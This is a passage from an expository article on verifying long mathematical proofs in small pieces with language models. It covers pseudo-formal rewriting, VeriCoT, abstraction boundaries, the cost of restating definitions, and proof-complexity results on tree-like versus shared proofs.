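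The next stage is block verification. For each module, a fresh call receives the module, the premises it inherits and the statements of the results it cites, but not their proofs. The checker assumes the cited results are true and decides whether the module's proof establishes its conclusion. It must also confirm that the conditions of each cited result hold where the proof uses that result.

A further call, the calibrator, receives the original proof, the rewritten proof and all the objections. It discards objections that are too minor to matter or that concern flaws the rewriting introduced. In the competition experiments, it also regraded every original step and could report errors that block verification had missed.

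The whole process can run several times, and one run that finds an error is enough to reject the proof. More runs catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. Ten modules and eight runs give 80 verdicts, so the calibrator has to remove most of the mistaken objections for the repetition to be useful.

### A lemma that grew stronger

Rewriting an argument this way can expose a misused result, like one in an AI-written solution to Problem 6 of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The solution proves early on that a certain set of numbers S cannot contain both d and −d. A later lemma uses this as if it meant that all the nonzero members of S have the same sign.

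The set {1, −2} satisfies the early result, because it contains 1 but not −1, and −2 but not 2, yet its members have different signs. A reader who saw the first statement a page earlier might easily misremember it as the second.

In the rewritten proof, the checker of the later lemma had the exact wording of the early result next to the sentence that misused it, and rejected the lemma. An organiser who summarised the early result as "S has no mixture of signs" would have hidden the mistake. Barkallah and colleagues chose this run as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the method succeeds.

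### What the theorem guarantees

Barkallah and colleagues also prove that the text for each call can stay short however long the proof is. They call a pseudo-formal proof "good" if it meets two conditions. The forest of inherited scope is at most D levels deep, and the premises, conclusion and proof of each module are at most L characters long, where D and L don't depend on the number of modules. A good proof with n modules then needs a number of calls proportional to n, and the context for each call is at most a fixed multiple of

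L(L + D + 1).

The bound comes from counting what a checker has to read. A module inherits from at most D others. It can cite at most L others, because its proof has only L characters and each citation uses at least one. Including the module itself, the checker reads at most L + D + 1 pieces of text, each with a length on the order of L. The rest of the proof of the bound uses a known result that a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, can imitate any fixed procedure by writing out the intermediate steps. This part assumes that the time needed to check a module grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

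The bound is far too high to be a practical estimate. With L = 1,000 characters and D = 3, it is about a million characters per call. But if a module cites four others, the checker reads only eight pieces, or about 8,000 characters (a few pages).

The theorem is about context length. It guarantees that a fixed-size transformer can reproduce the decisions of a given checking procedure, but those decisions may be wrong. It also assumes that someone has already rewritten the argument well, which may be the hardest part, and it doesn't show that every long argument has a good rewriting. Fifty pages of definitions that all apply at once don't fit into three short ancestors. The last step of a proof with a thousand cases cites a thousand results, although an author could avoid this by combining the cases in small groups.

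The formal definition of a checker's context also has a gap, because it includes the premises that a cited module lists but not those it inherits. Suppose module A, the even case, contains a lemma that n²/4 is a whole number, and the lemma inherits "n is even" without repeating it. If the proof of B cites this lemma, the context will not include "n is even", the assumption that makes the citation invalid. This could happen because the rules for research proofs let a module cite almost any earlier one. Adding the premises that each cited module inherits would close the gap, and the context would still not grow with n.

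In practice, the average block-verification call did not get longer as the competition solutions got longer. This supports the theorem's conditions only mildly, because the solutions average about nine steps and the instructions capped the depth at three levels.

### Results on competition and research proofs

Barkallah and colleagues compared their method with a single call that reads the whole proof and lists its errors. Recall here is the share of known errors that a method finds, and precision is the share of its reported errors that match a known one.

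The first test ran GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, on the 200 solutions in *Hard2Verify*. With eight runs, both methods found around 90 per cent of the faulty steps, but the pseudo-formal method flagged 28 per cent fewer correct steps per proof. It also recognised considerably more of the faulty proofs, though its precision on whole proofs was not consistently better.

Errors in research papers were much harder to find. The second test used 100 papers with 109 errors that their authors later disclosed. In one paper, the proof placed one set inside another but ignored one of the two equations that define the larger set. The author no longer knows whether the paper's main result is true. Even with eight runs, both methods missed roughly 40 per cent of the known errors. The pseudo-formal method found more of the known errors than the single call and raised fewer objections that matched none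 of them.

Those figures could be too high or too low. The grading compared only the location of an error, so a mistaken objection to the right theorem counted as a success. Some objections that matched no disclosed error may also be correct, because authors don't know about or disclose every error.

The third test used GPT-5.5 with web search on the 16 refereed solutions to the second batch of *First Proof* questions. To get credit for finding an error, a method had to give both the right place and the right reason. In a single run, the pseudo-formal method had a recall of 0.66 and a precision of 0.77, compared with 0.54 and 0.76 for the whole-proof call. The set has only 24 errors, so the gain in recall amounts to about three errors. More runs raised the pseudo-formal method's recall to 0.71 and barely changed the whole-proof call's.

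Another model decided which objections matched the errors the referees had found, and it was not very reliable. The researchers checked eight matches it had credited to the pseudo-formal method and disagreed with two. If a quarter of all that method's matches were wrong, its recall would fall from 0.66 to about 0.5. The same correction would probably lower the other method's score too, but nobody checked its matches.

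The extra accuracy is expensive. Eight runs over the 200 *Hard2Verify* solutions cost $264 with the pseudo-formal method and $30 with the single whole-proof call, and the research papers cost $772 and $76. One pseudo-formal run costs about as much as nine or ten whole-proof calls, so a fair comparison would give both methods the same budget. On the 16 refereed proofs, at least, additional whole-proof calls found almost nothing new, so they were not a good substitute for the pseudo-formal method.

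| Stage on *Hard2Verify* | Calls | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the proof | 1,600 | $66 |
| Comparing the rewriting with the original | 15,826 | $70 |
| Block verification | 15,857 | $92 |
| Calibration | 1,600 | $36 |

Only about a third of the money pays for checking modules, and half pays for the rewriting and the comparison with the original.

### Which parts of the method help?

Shorter context is probably not the main reason for the improvement on *Hard2Verify*. The input to a block-verification call averaged about 1,700 tokens, including instructions, compared with about 2,600 for a whole-proof call. Current models rarely make errors because of input length when the text is that short. Barkallah and colleagues therefore removed or replaced parts of the method to find out what each contributes.

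In one version, a model judged each original step separately, given the entire solution. This needs about as many calls as block verification, since the average solution has 9.3 steps and the average rewriting has 9.9 modules. The model became less likely to report errors, and it took six runs, or about 56 calls per solution, to match the recall of one whole-proof call. So dividing the work into many small judgements does not by itself explain the method's success.

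Another version showed the model only the step and the problem statement. It had lower recall and precision than the version with the full solution, however many runs it had. This is the study's most direct evidence of what happens when a checker lacks the rest of an argument, but *Hard2Verify* exaggerates the drop in performance because it counts a valid step as wrong if the step relies on an earlier mistake.

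Rewriting helped even when the parts were not checked separately. A single call given both the original solution and the complete rewriting did better than one given only the original, though not as well as the full method. Stating the assumptions and conclusion of each part evidently makes a proof easier to judge, even for a reader who sees all of it. Leaving out the comparison with the original hurt performance only slightly and reduced the cost by about a quarter.

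The method did worse than the whole-proof call when the calibrator was replaced with a call that only mapped the block objections onto the original steps. The benchmark's scoring rule and flaws introduced by the rewriting may each account for part of that.

The case for local checking is weaker because the calibrator and the model that rewrites the proof both read all of it. The experiments therefore show that local checks improve a judgement when another component has read the whole proof, but not that local checks are enough alone.

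Barkallah and colleagues suggest training models to write in modules from the start, which would remove the need for translation. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) train a small model to solve logic puzzles in a similar style. For each step, the model gives a label, the statements the step depends on (fewer than five), the rule it applies and a conclusion in formal notation. A program then checks the step. In training, a correct answer receives a reward of 1 if every step passes and 0.3 otherwise. However, the formal lines may not cover everything in the prose beside them, so an unsound explanation can still receive the full reward.

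### Supplying the premises that the author left out

In Pseudo-Formalization, the rewriting model may not add reasons that the author didn't give. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for the unstated premises of each step, writes them down and uses the logic solver Z3 to test whether the step follows.

In VeriCoT's example, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. A document grants a benefit to children under 21 who live with a parent, and a model has to determine whether Charlie qualifies in 2023. Its second step is "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023". A program that has no information about ages can't derive this from the birth year alone. VeriCoT therefore adds the common-sense premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. Since 2023 − 2005 = 18, the step now follows.

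The third step is that a child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies. VeriCoT finds the rule about children under 21 in the document and adds it as a premise. It labels each premise by its source, so a person can inspect the premises without reconstructing the reasoning.

A step can fail in three ways. It is "ungrounded" if the system finds no premises that support it, a "contradiction" if it conflicts with what the system has already established, and "untranslatable" if the system can't express it in the logic that Z3 accepts. The categories are easy to confuse. A step claiming that Charlie is at most 15 would be ungrounded, because nothing establishes that limit. Feng and colleagues write that the premise about ages would contradict this step, but a 14-year-old satisfies both.

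Making a premise explicit can also reveal a mistake. In a biomedical example, a model generated an argument that certain pores in cell membranes could deliver large drug molecules. According to the source material, the pores let through molecules of up to 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass). VeriCoT added the premise that large molecules of this kind weigh more than 1,000 daltons. Z3 then found the contradiction, but a checker without that premise could have accepted the argument.

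Most of what the system can verify comes from the inferred premises. The table covers reasoning by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. A chain of reasoning passed only if every step passed.

| Questions | Chains that passed | Chains that passed without inferred premises | Right answers among chains that passed | Right answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (logic puzzles) | 45.2% | 3.3% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
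| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 25.3% | 2.9% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| SARA (tax law) | 15.2% | 0.6% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

On the logic puzzles, passing was good evidence that the answer was right. In biomedicine and law, fewer than 90 chains passed in each collection, so the differences between the last two columns could be due to chance. The figures also measure the final answer, not the reasoning. About five in six tax-law chains with a right answer failed, and some of those probably should have, since a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

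A system that can add premises can make almost any step valid. To get from "n² is even" to "n is prime", it can add "if n² is even, then n is prime". VeriCoT rejects premises that contradict what it has already established, but a false premise can be consistent with all of that. In an optional check, a language model judges whether each premise is acceptable. The model accepted between 84 and 93 per cent of the common-sense premises, depending on the collection, so a fair number remained doubtful. Feng and colleagues therefore claim only that the formal version of the reasoning follows from the inferred premises, not that the premises or the translation are correct.

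Long lists of premises may slow Z3 down, but they don't make its reasoning less accurate, as they might a language model's. The premises must be consistent, because in ordinary logic a contradiction entails every statement. The hard part of the context problem is therefore left to the model that must find the premises in the source and recognise what the author assumed.

In the later version of Pseudo-Formalization, used for the refereed proofs, Barkallah and colleagues still forbid the rewriting model to add anything, but they let the checker fill routine gaps if it records what was missing and how it filled the gap. The checker also has to list each condition of every cited result and explain why it holds. A specialist who reads these records could notice a convention the author left unstated, such as the one about linear groups.

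### Citing a property instead of a definition

A complete list of premises may still be hard to use, because each term can depend on a long chain of definitions. In the software proofs of *VeriSoftBench*, chain length was the best predictor of failure. Restating the definitions would not shorten the chain, but a module can sometimes avoid the chain by citing only the property of the object that its proof uses.

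Real numbers are an example. Textbooks construct them from either sets or sequences of fractions, and both constructions take pages. A proof in calculus doesn't need either construction, because it can rely on the property that any nonempty set of real numbers with an upper bound has a least upper bound. Once someone has proved this property from a construction, others can use it without knowing how the construction works.

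Commelin and Topaz (2023), in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics*, call this separation an abstraction boundary. A specification lists the properties that other parts of an argument may use and leaves out the details of the construction. The idea is common in software, where a programmer can call a sorting function without reading its code. Mathematicians use it whenever they apply a theorem without following its proof.

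In the example of the ring from page one, suppose the module containing "take the identity of R" must list "R has an identity" as a premise. Its checker can then pass the step without seeing the definition of a ring, and the textbook meaning of "ring" can't mislead it. The module that cites this one must show that R has an identity. A checker who has page one can see that some of the rings allowed there have none, so an error that was missed before can now be caught as an unmet premise.

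Commelin and Topaz led the liquid tensor experiment, which used abstraction boundaries on a large scale. About a dozen mathematicians and several computer scientists translated a theorem by Dustin Clausen and Peter Scholze into Lean. The theorem combines several fields, and Scholze had asked for a formal check partly because he could not keep all the objects in his head at once and thought readers of the proof would have the same trouble. The team finished in July 2022.

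The proof uses "condensed abelian groups" in many places, and often needs only the fact that they form an abelian category, a setting in which standard algebraic tools work. In Lean, a contributor can state such a fact and write "sorry" in place of its proof. Everyone else can use the fact at once, and Lean keeps track of the missing proof. If a later argument depends on how to add two maps between these groups, the team can state that property separately and leave its proof for later too.

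This is an unusually strict test of context locality, because a contributor who uses a property before anyone has written the construction behind it cannot rely on that construction's details. Commelin and Topaz report that people could work on one part without remembering, or even understanding, the project as a whole. Their account comes from the people who ran the project and is not a controlled comparison, but Lean checked the finished proof in full.

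Lean enforces a similar boundary around proofs. Once it has checked a lemma, only the statement remains available, so later proofs can't refer to an object built inside the lemma's proof. To reuse such an object, an author has to name and define it separately. In prose, mathematicians often refer to these objects by writing that a claim follows "by the proof of" some lemma, which sends the checker back through several pages. Barkallah and colleagues adopted Lean's rule for research proofs. A module may cite only the statement of another, so the rewriting model has to move any object that other modules need into the statement.

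When a module is written in ordinary prose, nothing stops a language model from checking it against its own definition of a ring instead of using only the properties the module lists. The checker may also reject a valid step if the list omits a property that the step needs, which the author can fix by adding the property and proving it.

A list can also describe more than one object, including the wrong one. The liquid tensor theorem concludes that certain groups, called Ext groups, are zero. If someone had defined every Ext group to be zero, the theorem would have been true but worthless. The main result depends on several thousand definitions, too many for a reader to inspect, so the team also proved short examples of how the defined objects behave. One example identifies a particular Ext group with the whole numbers modulo n, which is not zero when n is greater than one, so the definition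 cannot make every Ext group zero. The examples could all miss a subtler mistake, and a reader who suspected one would have to read the definitions.

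## How much larger does an argument become when every step restates its definitions?

Few arguments need several thousand definitions, as the liquid tensor experiment did, but even fifty become expensive when a thousand checkers each have to read them. If step i has sᵢ tokens and its checker receives cᵢ tokens of context, the total reading for n steps is

R = (s₁ + c₁) + (s₂ + c₂) + … + (sₙ + cₙ).

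The step lengths add up to roughly the length of the argument, but the context lengths can total far more because a definition counts once for every checker who receives it.

### A thousand steps and fifty definitions

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps of 100 tokens each and 50 definitions of 60 tokens each. The steps take up 100,000 tokens and the definitions 3,000, so one person checking the whole argument would read 103,000 tokens. An organiser who gives each step to a separate checker could include only the three definitions that the step uses directly, those three plus nine more that they rely on, or all 50.

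| Definitions sent with each step | Tokens per checker | Total reading | Compared with the argument | Hours of human reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 280 | 280,000 | 2.7 times | 14 |
| 12 | 820 | 820,000 | 8 times | 41 |
| 50 | 3,100 | 3,100,000 | 30 times | 155 |

(The hours assume 250 words a minute and three quarters of a word per token, with no time to think. A single reader would need about five hours for the whole argument.)

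Sending three definitions with each step nearly triples the reading, but each of the thousand checkers still finishes in under a minute. Sending all 50 becomes less practical as arguments grow. If an argument's length and its number of definitions both double, the total with three definitions per step doubles to 560,000 tokens, while the total with every definition nearly quadruples to 12.2 million.

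Smaller steps also mean more reading. If the organiser cuts the same argument into 2,000 steps of 50 tokens and still sends three definitions with each, the total rises from 280,000 to 460,000 tokens. The total would stay the same only if halving a step also halved the definitions it needs, which often won't happen. For example, a checker needs the definition of a ring even for a step as short as "Take the identity of R".

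### Text written, read and processed

An author can write each definition once and let a program copy it into each step that needs it. Inherited scope has the same effect in the format that Barkallah and colleagues use. The written argument therefore stays close to 103,000 tokens, even if the checkers together read several times as much.

A language model may also process less text than it receives. A transformer's intermediate results for the opening of a text don't depend on what comes later, so software can store them and reuse them in every call with the same opening. If every call begins with the same 50 definitions in the same order, the model has to process those 3,000 tokens only once, plus the 100,000 tokens of steps, for a total of 103,000. Calls that each include three definitions chosen for that step rarely share an opening, so the model may have to process all 280,000 tokens.

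Sending everything can thus require less new processing than sending a careful selection. The stored results still take up memory, though, and the model reads them for each new token. If a reused token costs a tenth as much as a new one, sending all 50 definitions costs as much as processing about 400,000 new tokens, which is more than sending three definitions but only about half as much as sending twelve. Sending all 50 would be cheaper than sending three only if reused tokens cost less than about 6 per cent as much as new ones.

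The saving doesn't improve accuracy, because the model still has all 50 definitions in its context, and the models that Xin and colleagues tested proved fewer theorems when they had surplus text. Human checkers don't get the saving, since each new person has to read the opening.

### When checking costs more than writing

Suppose it takes k times as long to write a token of the argument as to read one. The total reading then takes more effort than the writing did once it exceeds k times the length of the argument, which here means

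R > 103,000k.

With k = 10, the limit is 1.03 million tokens, which allows up to 15 definitions per step. For original research, k is much larger. A mathematician may spend 2,000 hours on a proof that takes five hours to read, so k is about 400, and even 155 hours of reading is less than a tenth of the time spent on the proof.

Checking a routine argument can cost more than having a model write it. If writing a token costs five times as much as reading one, checking is cheaper than writing with three definitions per step but more expensive with twelve. With five votes on each step, even three definitions bring the total reading to 1.4 million tokens, almost 14 times the length of the argument. An organiser might then do better to have a second author derive the conclusion independently, although two authors can make the same mistake.

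### Measured growth in ordinary prose

For the competition solutions in *Hard2Verify*, the block-verification calls together use about 16,800 input tokens per solution, 6.5 times as many as a single whole-proof call. Part of the increase comes from instructions, which are repeated in every call.

In the *Hard2Verify* test, Barkallah and colleagues made a new rewriting for each of the eight runs. For the refereed research proofs, they later saved money by rewriting each proof once and reusing the result in every run. At the earlier prices, this would have reduced the total from $264 to about $145. However, a mistake in the only rewriting affects every run.

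Fact-checkers have a simpler version of this problem. They split a text into short claims, and nobody can check "she won a medal in 1986" without knowing who "she" is. Rewriting a claim so that it makes sense on its own is called decontextualising. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, measured how much longer this makes the claims and whether the extra words help.

Gunjal and Durrett took 726 claims from model-written biographies of people who share a name with someone else. GPT-4 Turbo rewrote the claims in three ways. One prompt let it add information fairly freely, and a second was more restrictive. The third, their own method, had the model first decide what would distinguish the person from others of the same name, such as a profession, and then add it. A smaller model checked each version against Wikipedia pages about all the people with that name. A verdict counted as correct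 only if it matched the human label and relied on the page about the right person.

| Version of the claim | Average length in words | Correct verdicts | Correct on supported claims | Correct on unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.6 | 68.7% | 77.5% | 22.4% |
| Restrictive prompt | 9.9 | 73.4% | 81.3% | 31.9% |
| Gunjal and Durrett's method | 15.0 | 74.7% | 81.5% | 38.8% |
| Free prompt | 15.6 | 76.2% | 84.3% | 33.6% |

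The restrictive prompt made claims about 30 per cent longer, and the other two methods roughly doubled their length. Because the original claims were short, doubling them added only seven or eight words, which is enough to identify a footballer but not to define a mathematical ring. The free prompt improved accuracy by 7.5 percentage points, and the restrictive prompt improved it by 4.7 with only about two extra words per claim.

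The checker still misjudged most unsupported claims after every kind of rewriting, so missing context was evidently not its main difficulty with them. With Gunjal and Durrett's method, false acceptances fell from 12.4 to 9.8 per cent of all claims, but supported claims for which the checker found no evidence rose from 1.8 to 4.8 per cent.

Such false rejections occur partly because every added detail must also be verified. For example, the model expanded "The album was released in 2018" to identify the album as the compilation "Blackpink in Your Area". The longer claim fails if a source confirms the date but doesn't mention that the album is a compilation. Gunjal and Durrett tested for this with 812 claims from another collection, using articles that a model had written to leave out one of the added details. With the free prompt, 9.6 per cent of the claims failed because of a detail they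 didn't need, compared with 1.7 per cent with the restrictive prompt. Ordinary sources would probably cause fewer failures, because they aren't written to omit these details.

Restated definitions carry less of this risk, because a checker takes a definition as given and doesn't look for evidence that it is true. The longer claims also weren't always clearer. The free prompt's versions were the longest on average, but in a sample of 25, human judges still found 28 per cent of them ambiguous, compared with 24 per cent for Gunjal and Durrett's method and 76 per cent for the restrictive prompt.

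### Unfolding multiplies where restating adds

Restating a definition means copying its text beside a step and leaving the defined term in place. Unfolding means replacing the term with its definition, then replacing any defined terms in that definition, until only basic terms remain.

Restating definitions takes about as much text as unfolding them, which means replacing each defined term until only the base term remains, when each definition uses the previous one once. When each uses it twice, unfolding takes far more text because the number of copies of the base term doubles at each level. The tenth definition unfolds into 2¹⁰ = 1,024 copies, while restating all ten takes 600 tokens if each has 60. At twenty levels, unfolding produces over a million copies, while restating takes 1,200 tokens.

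Chains of more than ten definitions do occur, as in *VeriSoftBench*, although the growth depends on how often each definition uses the earlier ones.

### Bourbaki's number 1

The most extreme known example comes from Bourbaki, the shared pen name of a group of mostly French mathematicians who set out to build mathematics on set theory. In 1956 Bourbaki defined the number 1 in a footnote. Mathias (1999), in *The ineffable name of 1*, calculated that the definition, written out in full, has 4,523,659,424,929 symbols, plus 1,179,618,517,981 links that show which symbols belong together. At 4 million symbols per book, it would fill more than a million books.

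The cause is the way Bourbaki defines "there exists". Its basic language has an operator τ instead, which picks an object, so that τₓ(R) stands for some x with the property R if there is one. "There is an x with the property R" then means that the object τₓ(R) has the property R. To write this out, one has to put a copy of τₓ(R), which itself contains R, everywhere that x appears in R. If R has L symbols and x appears m times, the new length is

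L − m + m(L + 1) = L(m + 1).

Each further "there exists" multiplies the length. In Mathias's example, R has 50 symbols, with x appearing twice and y five times. Unfolding the inner part of "there is an x such that there is a y such that R" gives 50 × 6 = 300 symbols, in which x appears 12 times. Unfolding the outer part then gives 300 × 13 = 3,900 symbols. Swapping the order of x and y gives an equivalent statement with only 2,400 symbols.

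Bourbaki's earlier edition treated the ordered pair (x, y) as a basic symbol. The 1970 edition defined it in terms of sets, which increased the unfolded length of the number 1 to about 2.4 × 10⁵⁴ symbols. The logician Robert Solovay wrote the program that calculated these totals. Mathias had estimated 2 × 10⁷³ for the longer version, and Solovay (1998) wrote to him with the lower figure. Unfolded lengths are evidently hard to guess, even for a specialist. But restating the new definition of an ordered pair would add only a few symbols to a step.

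A different definition avoids nearly all of this growth. Mathias found that Bourbaki's own language can define 1 in 176 symbols, as a set with a member that equals all its members. For larger numbers, set theorists usually define n as the set of all smaller whole numbers, which takes on the order of 2ⁿ symbols when unfolded. Mathias describes another definition that identifies the same set by its properties, and its length grows only as n². For n = 30, ignoring constant factors, the first definition has about a billion symbols and the second about 900.

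### What happens when every theorem is copied?

Proofs grow by the same doubling when a copy of an earlier theorem's proof replaces each reference to it. Metamath is a language for proofs that a computer can check back to the axioms. In its main library, the proof that 2 + 2 = 4 uses 2,913 smaller theorems with a total of 26,323 steps, and the longest chain of theorems is 184 layers deep. The proof is long partly because the library treats 2 and 4 as complex numbers, which it constructs from sets.

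At one step a second, a person could check all 26,323 steps in a little over seven hours. But if every use of a theorem were replaced by a full copy of its proof, there would be about 7.4 × 10²⁸ steps, not counting some notation that would also need unfolding. An increase of that size takes growth of only about 36 per cent per layer over 184 layers.

In *Trying to understand 2p2e4*, a thread on Metamath's mailing list, the user Anarcocap-socdem (2024) reported much smaller figures from a newer version of the library. The proof now used 619 theorems with 12,178 steps, or about 5.9 × 10¹² steps when fully expanded. Mario Carneiro, one of Metamath's developers, replied that the library had since separated the real numbers from their construction. The new count therefore stops at a list of the real numbers' basic properties, which the library proves elsewhere.

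This is the kind of abstraction boundary that Commelin and Topaz describe. Its effect depends greatly on whether checkers can reuse results. The shared proof shrank by a little over half, and the expanded proof by a factor of about 10¹⁶. Other changes to the library may account for some of the difference.

Metamath's software calculates the size of the expanded proof without writing it out. A tree in the style of plain HCH would have to do all the expanded work unless it saved its answers.

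### Can definitions be removed more cheaply?

The figures for Bourbaki come from replacing each term literally, but a much shorter statement may mean the same thing. Avigad (2003) proved in *Eliminating Definitions and Skolem Functions in First-Order Logic* that if a theory in classical first-order logic proves that at least two objects exist, one can remove the definitions from any of its proofs in polynomial time. First-order logic can make statements about "every" object or "some" object, and is the usual logic for set theory and arithmetic. Avigad (2001), a conference version with the same title, states the result as a polynomial bound on the growth in length. The new proof is no longer than some fixed power of the old length, such as its square or cube.

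Most theories that mathematicians use meet this condition. In arithmetic, for instance, 0 and 1 are different.

Rephrasing a definition can avoid the doubling. Suppose P is a property of whole numbers that takes a page to describe, and Q(n) means that n + 1 and n + 2 both have P. Unfolding Q(n) literally requires two copies of that page. The equivalent statement "every m that equals n + 1 or n + 2 has P" requires only one. For a chain of ten such definitions, each built on the one before, rephrasing adds ten short phrases instead of producing 1,024 copies of P.

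That wording doesn't work for "n + 1 has P but n + 2 does not", which asserts P of one number and denies it of another. Having at least two objects helps here, because one can stand for "yes" and another for "no". A table can then pair each number with the answer to whether it has P, and the definition requires (n + 1, yes) and (n + 2, no) to be in the table. "Every pair that equals one of these two is in the table" expresses this and describes the table only once.

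Avigad proved a similar result for Skolem functions, which name objects that a proof chooses without defining. If a proof has shown that there is always a prime larger than n, the author may write "let p(n) be such a prime" and use p from then on. One can remove these names in polynomial time too, but the theory has to be strong enough to represent finite functions.

Polynomial growth can still be impractical. For an argument of 100,000 tokens, quadratic growth could mean ten billion tokens, far more than the 3.1 million needed to send every definition to every step. The rewritten statements would also be harder to read, since few people would recognise a property in a sentence about pairs in a table. Metamath's expanded proof was so long because it copied every theorem at each use, which is different from removing definitions.

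### Frege and extended Frege

Nobody knows whether a similar result holds for propositional logic, which has no objects and only combines whole statements with words such as "and", "or" and "not". Its standard textbook proof systems are called Frege systems. In an extended Frege system, an author can also abbreviate any formula with a new letter q by adding an axiom that q is true exactly when the formula is. Later abbreviations can use earlier ones, so unfolding them can cause the same doubling.

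The solution with "every m" can't be used here, because there are no numbers or other objects for m to refer to. A first-order theory with only one object has much the same problem, since "every object" then refers to a single thing. This helps explain why Avigad's theorem requires at least two objects.

Nobody knows whether every statement with an extended Frege proof also has a Frege proof that is at most polynomially longer. Disproving this would require finding statements that have short proofs with abbreviations but no comparably short proofs without them. Logicians have tried for decades, with little success, to prove that even one family of true propositional statements needs very long Frege proofs. Nor has anyone found a general way to remove abbreviations without too much repetition, which would show that the answer is yes.

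An organiser can send each step with the axiom defining each abbreviation it uses. In a chain of 50 abbreviations, a checker would need at most 50 short axioms, while replacing every abbreviation with its full definition could produce 2⁵⁰ copies of the first formula, or about a million billion.

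## Can every long argument be checked with a small working context?

Checkers can judge a formal proof of any length in small pieces if they share a reliable record of its earlier lines. Without that record, some short proofs become far too long to write out. Researchers in proof complexity, the branch of logic that studies how long proofs have to be, have measured the difference.

### Two earlier lines at a time

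Resolution is a simple system of logic. Each line is a clause, meaning a list of statements joined by "or", some with "not" in front. It has essentially one rule. If one clause contains x and another contains "not x", the author may drop both and join what remains. For example, "rain or sun" and "not rain or wet" give "sun or wet". To refute a set of clauses (to show that they can't all be true), the author applies the rule until a clause has nothing left in it.

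To check a step, a checker needs only the new clause and the two earlier clauses it came from, however long the refutation is. But every checker must see the same record. For example, line 5,000 might cite line 12. If the checker of line 5,000 sees a different line 12 from the one another checker approved, every step can look valid even though the refutation proves nothing.

### When nobody can reuse a result

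In tree-like resolution, each derived line may serve as a premise only once. Anyone who needs it again must rederive it from the starting clauses, as in plain HCH. Repeating the derivation of every shared result turns a refutation of S lines into a tree of at most 2^S lines. This is only an upper bound, because a different tree might reach the contradiction in fewer lines.

*Near Optimal Separation of Tree-Like and General Resolution* (Ben-Sasson, Impagliazzo and Wigderson, 2004) presents contradictions for which every tree is large. Each is built from a network in which every point above the bottom has two input points. Each point v has two variables, v₀ and v₁, and counts as "on" if at least one of them is true. The clauses contradict one another by requiring every bottom point to be on, every point to be on if both its inputs are, and the top point to be off.

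With sharing, an author can work upwards and derive "v₀ or v₁" once for each point. A triangular network of 52 rows, with one point at the top and 52 at the bottom, has 1,378 points. Each point above the bottom row has the two points below it as inputs, and deriving its clause takes six applications of the rule. The refutation therefore has about 13,000 lines, including the starting clauses.

The size of a tree depends on how many intermediate results one has to remember while working up the network. A pebble game measures this number. A player may put a pebble on a bottom point at any time, or on a higher point when both its inputs have pebbles, and may remove any pebble. The pebbling number is the fewest pebbles needed to reach the top. For the triangle with 52 rows, it is 53.

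Ben-Sasson and colleagues connect pebbles to trees through a game between a Prover and a Delayer. The Prover names a variable. The Delayer either gives it a value or scores a point by letting the Prover choose. The game ends when the values make one of the starting clauses false. A Prover who has a tree-like refutation can follow it from the final line towards the starting clauses. Whenever the Delayer leaves the choice open, the Prover takes the smaller of the two branches, which at least halves the remaining tree. The Delayer can therefore score at most log₂ S points if the tree has S lines.

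Ben-Sasson and colleagues give the Delayer a strategy that always scores at least the pebbling number minus three. For the triangle, this means at least 50 points, so every tree-like refutation has at least 2⁵⁰ lines (about 10¹⁵), compared with 13,000 for the shared refutation.

Other networks with n points need about n/log n pebbles. Their shared refutations have length proportional to n, while their tree-like refutations have length exponential in n/log n. The gap can't get much wider, because any refutation with S lines has a tree-like version whose length is at most exponential in S log log S / log S.

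A tree-shaped proof could easily handle some networks of this kind if each point had only one variable. The author could start with "the top is off" and infer that at least one of its two inputs is off. Working downwards, the author keeps a single clause listing points, at least one of which must be off, and replaces one point with its inputs at each step. Each new clause carries forward the points still to be replaced, so the author needs no shared record and uses each derived clause only once. The proof takes about one step per point.

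### Carrying the whole proof along

In Frege systems, the textbook systems for propositional logic, an author can rewrite any shared proof as a tree-like one, because a line can join statements with "and" as well as "or". Krajíček gives the construction in *Propositional proof complexity I*. If the shared proof has lines θ₁, θ₂, θ₃ and so on, the tree-like version derives θ₁, then "θ₁ and θ₂", then "θ₁ and θ₂ and θ₃", until one line contains the whole proof.

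To add line 501, the author first proves separately that the conjunction of the first 500 lines implies the conjunction of the first 501. The implication holds because the premises of line 501 are among the first 500 lines. The author then combines this implication with the conjunction of the first 500 lines. This step uses that conjunction as a premise exactly once.

If the original has 1,000 lines of 20 symbols each, the long lines contain

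20 × (1 + 2 + … + 1,000) = 10,010,000

symbols, about 500 times as many as the original's 20,000. This leaves out the "and" signs and the linking proofs. For a proof with m symbols and k lines, Krajíček bounds the total by a constant times mk log k, which is 200 million here before the constant. That is a large increase, but it is polynomial, whereas the growth in resolution can be nearly exponential.

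It doesn't give the checkers a small context, because the last line repeats the entire proof and whoever judges it has to read all 20,000 symbols. A more compact construction carries forward only the results that the next stretch of the proof uses. The total then grows roughly as m(log k)², or about 2 million symbols in this example, but the longest lines can still be about as long as the original proof. Extended Frege allows the long lines to be abbreviated, but checkers would then have to look up the abbreviations in a shared record.

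The construction also depends on how much a single line can express. A resolution clause can't contain "and", so it can't hold several earlier clauses at once. Nguyen (2007), in *Separating DAG-Like and Tree-Like Proof Systems*, shows that even under a milder restriction, where lines may combine "and" and "or" only up to some fixed depth, some statements have polynomial-size proofs but no polynomial-size tree-like proofs.

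Carrying only the assumptions takes much less work than carrying all the results. In *On the Deduction Rule and the Number of Proof Lines*, Bonet and Buss study proofs in which every line lists the assumptions it rests on. They translate each line into an ordinary Frege formula of the form "if A₁ and A₂ and A₃, then B", then add the lines needed to connect the formulas. Earlier lines remain available for reuse.

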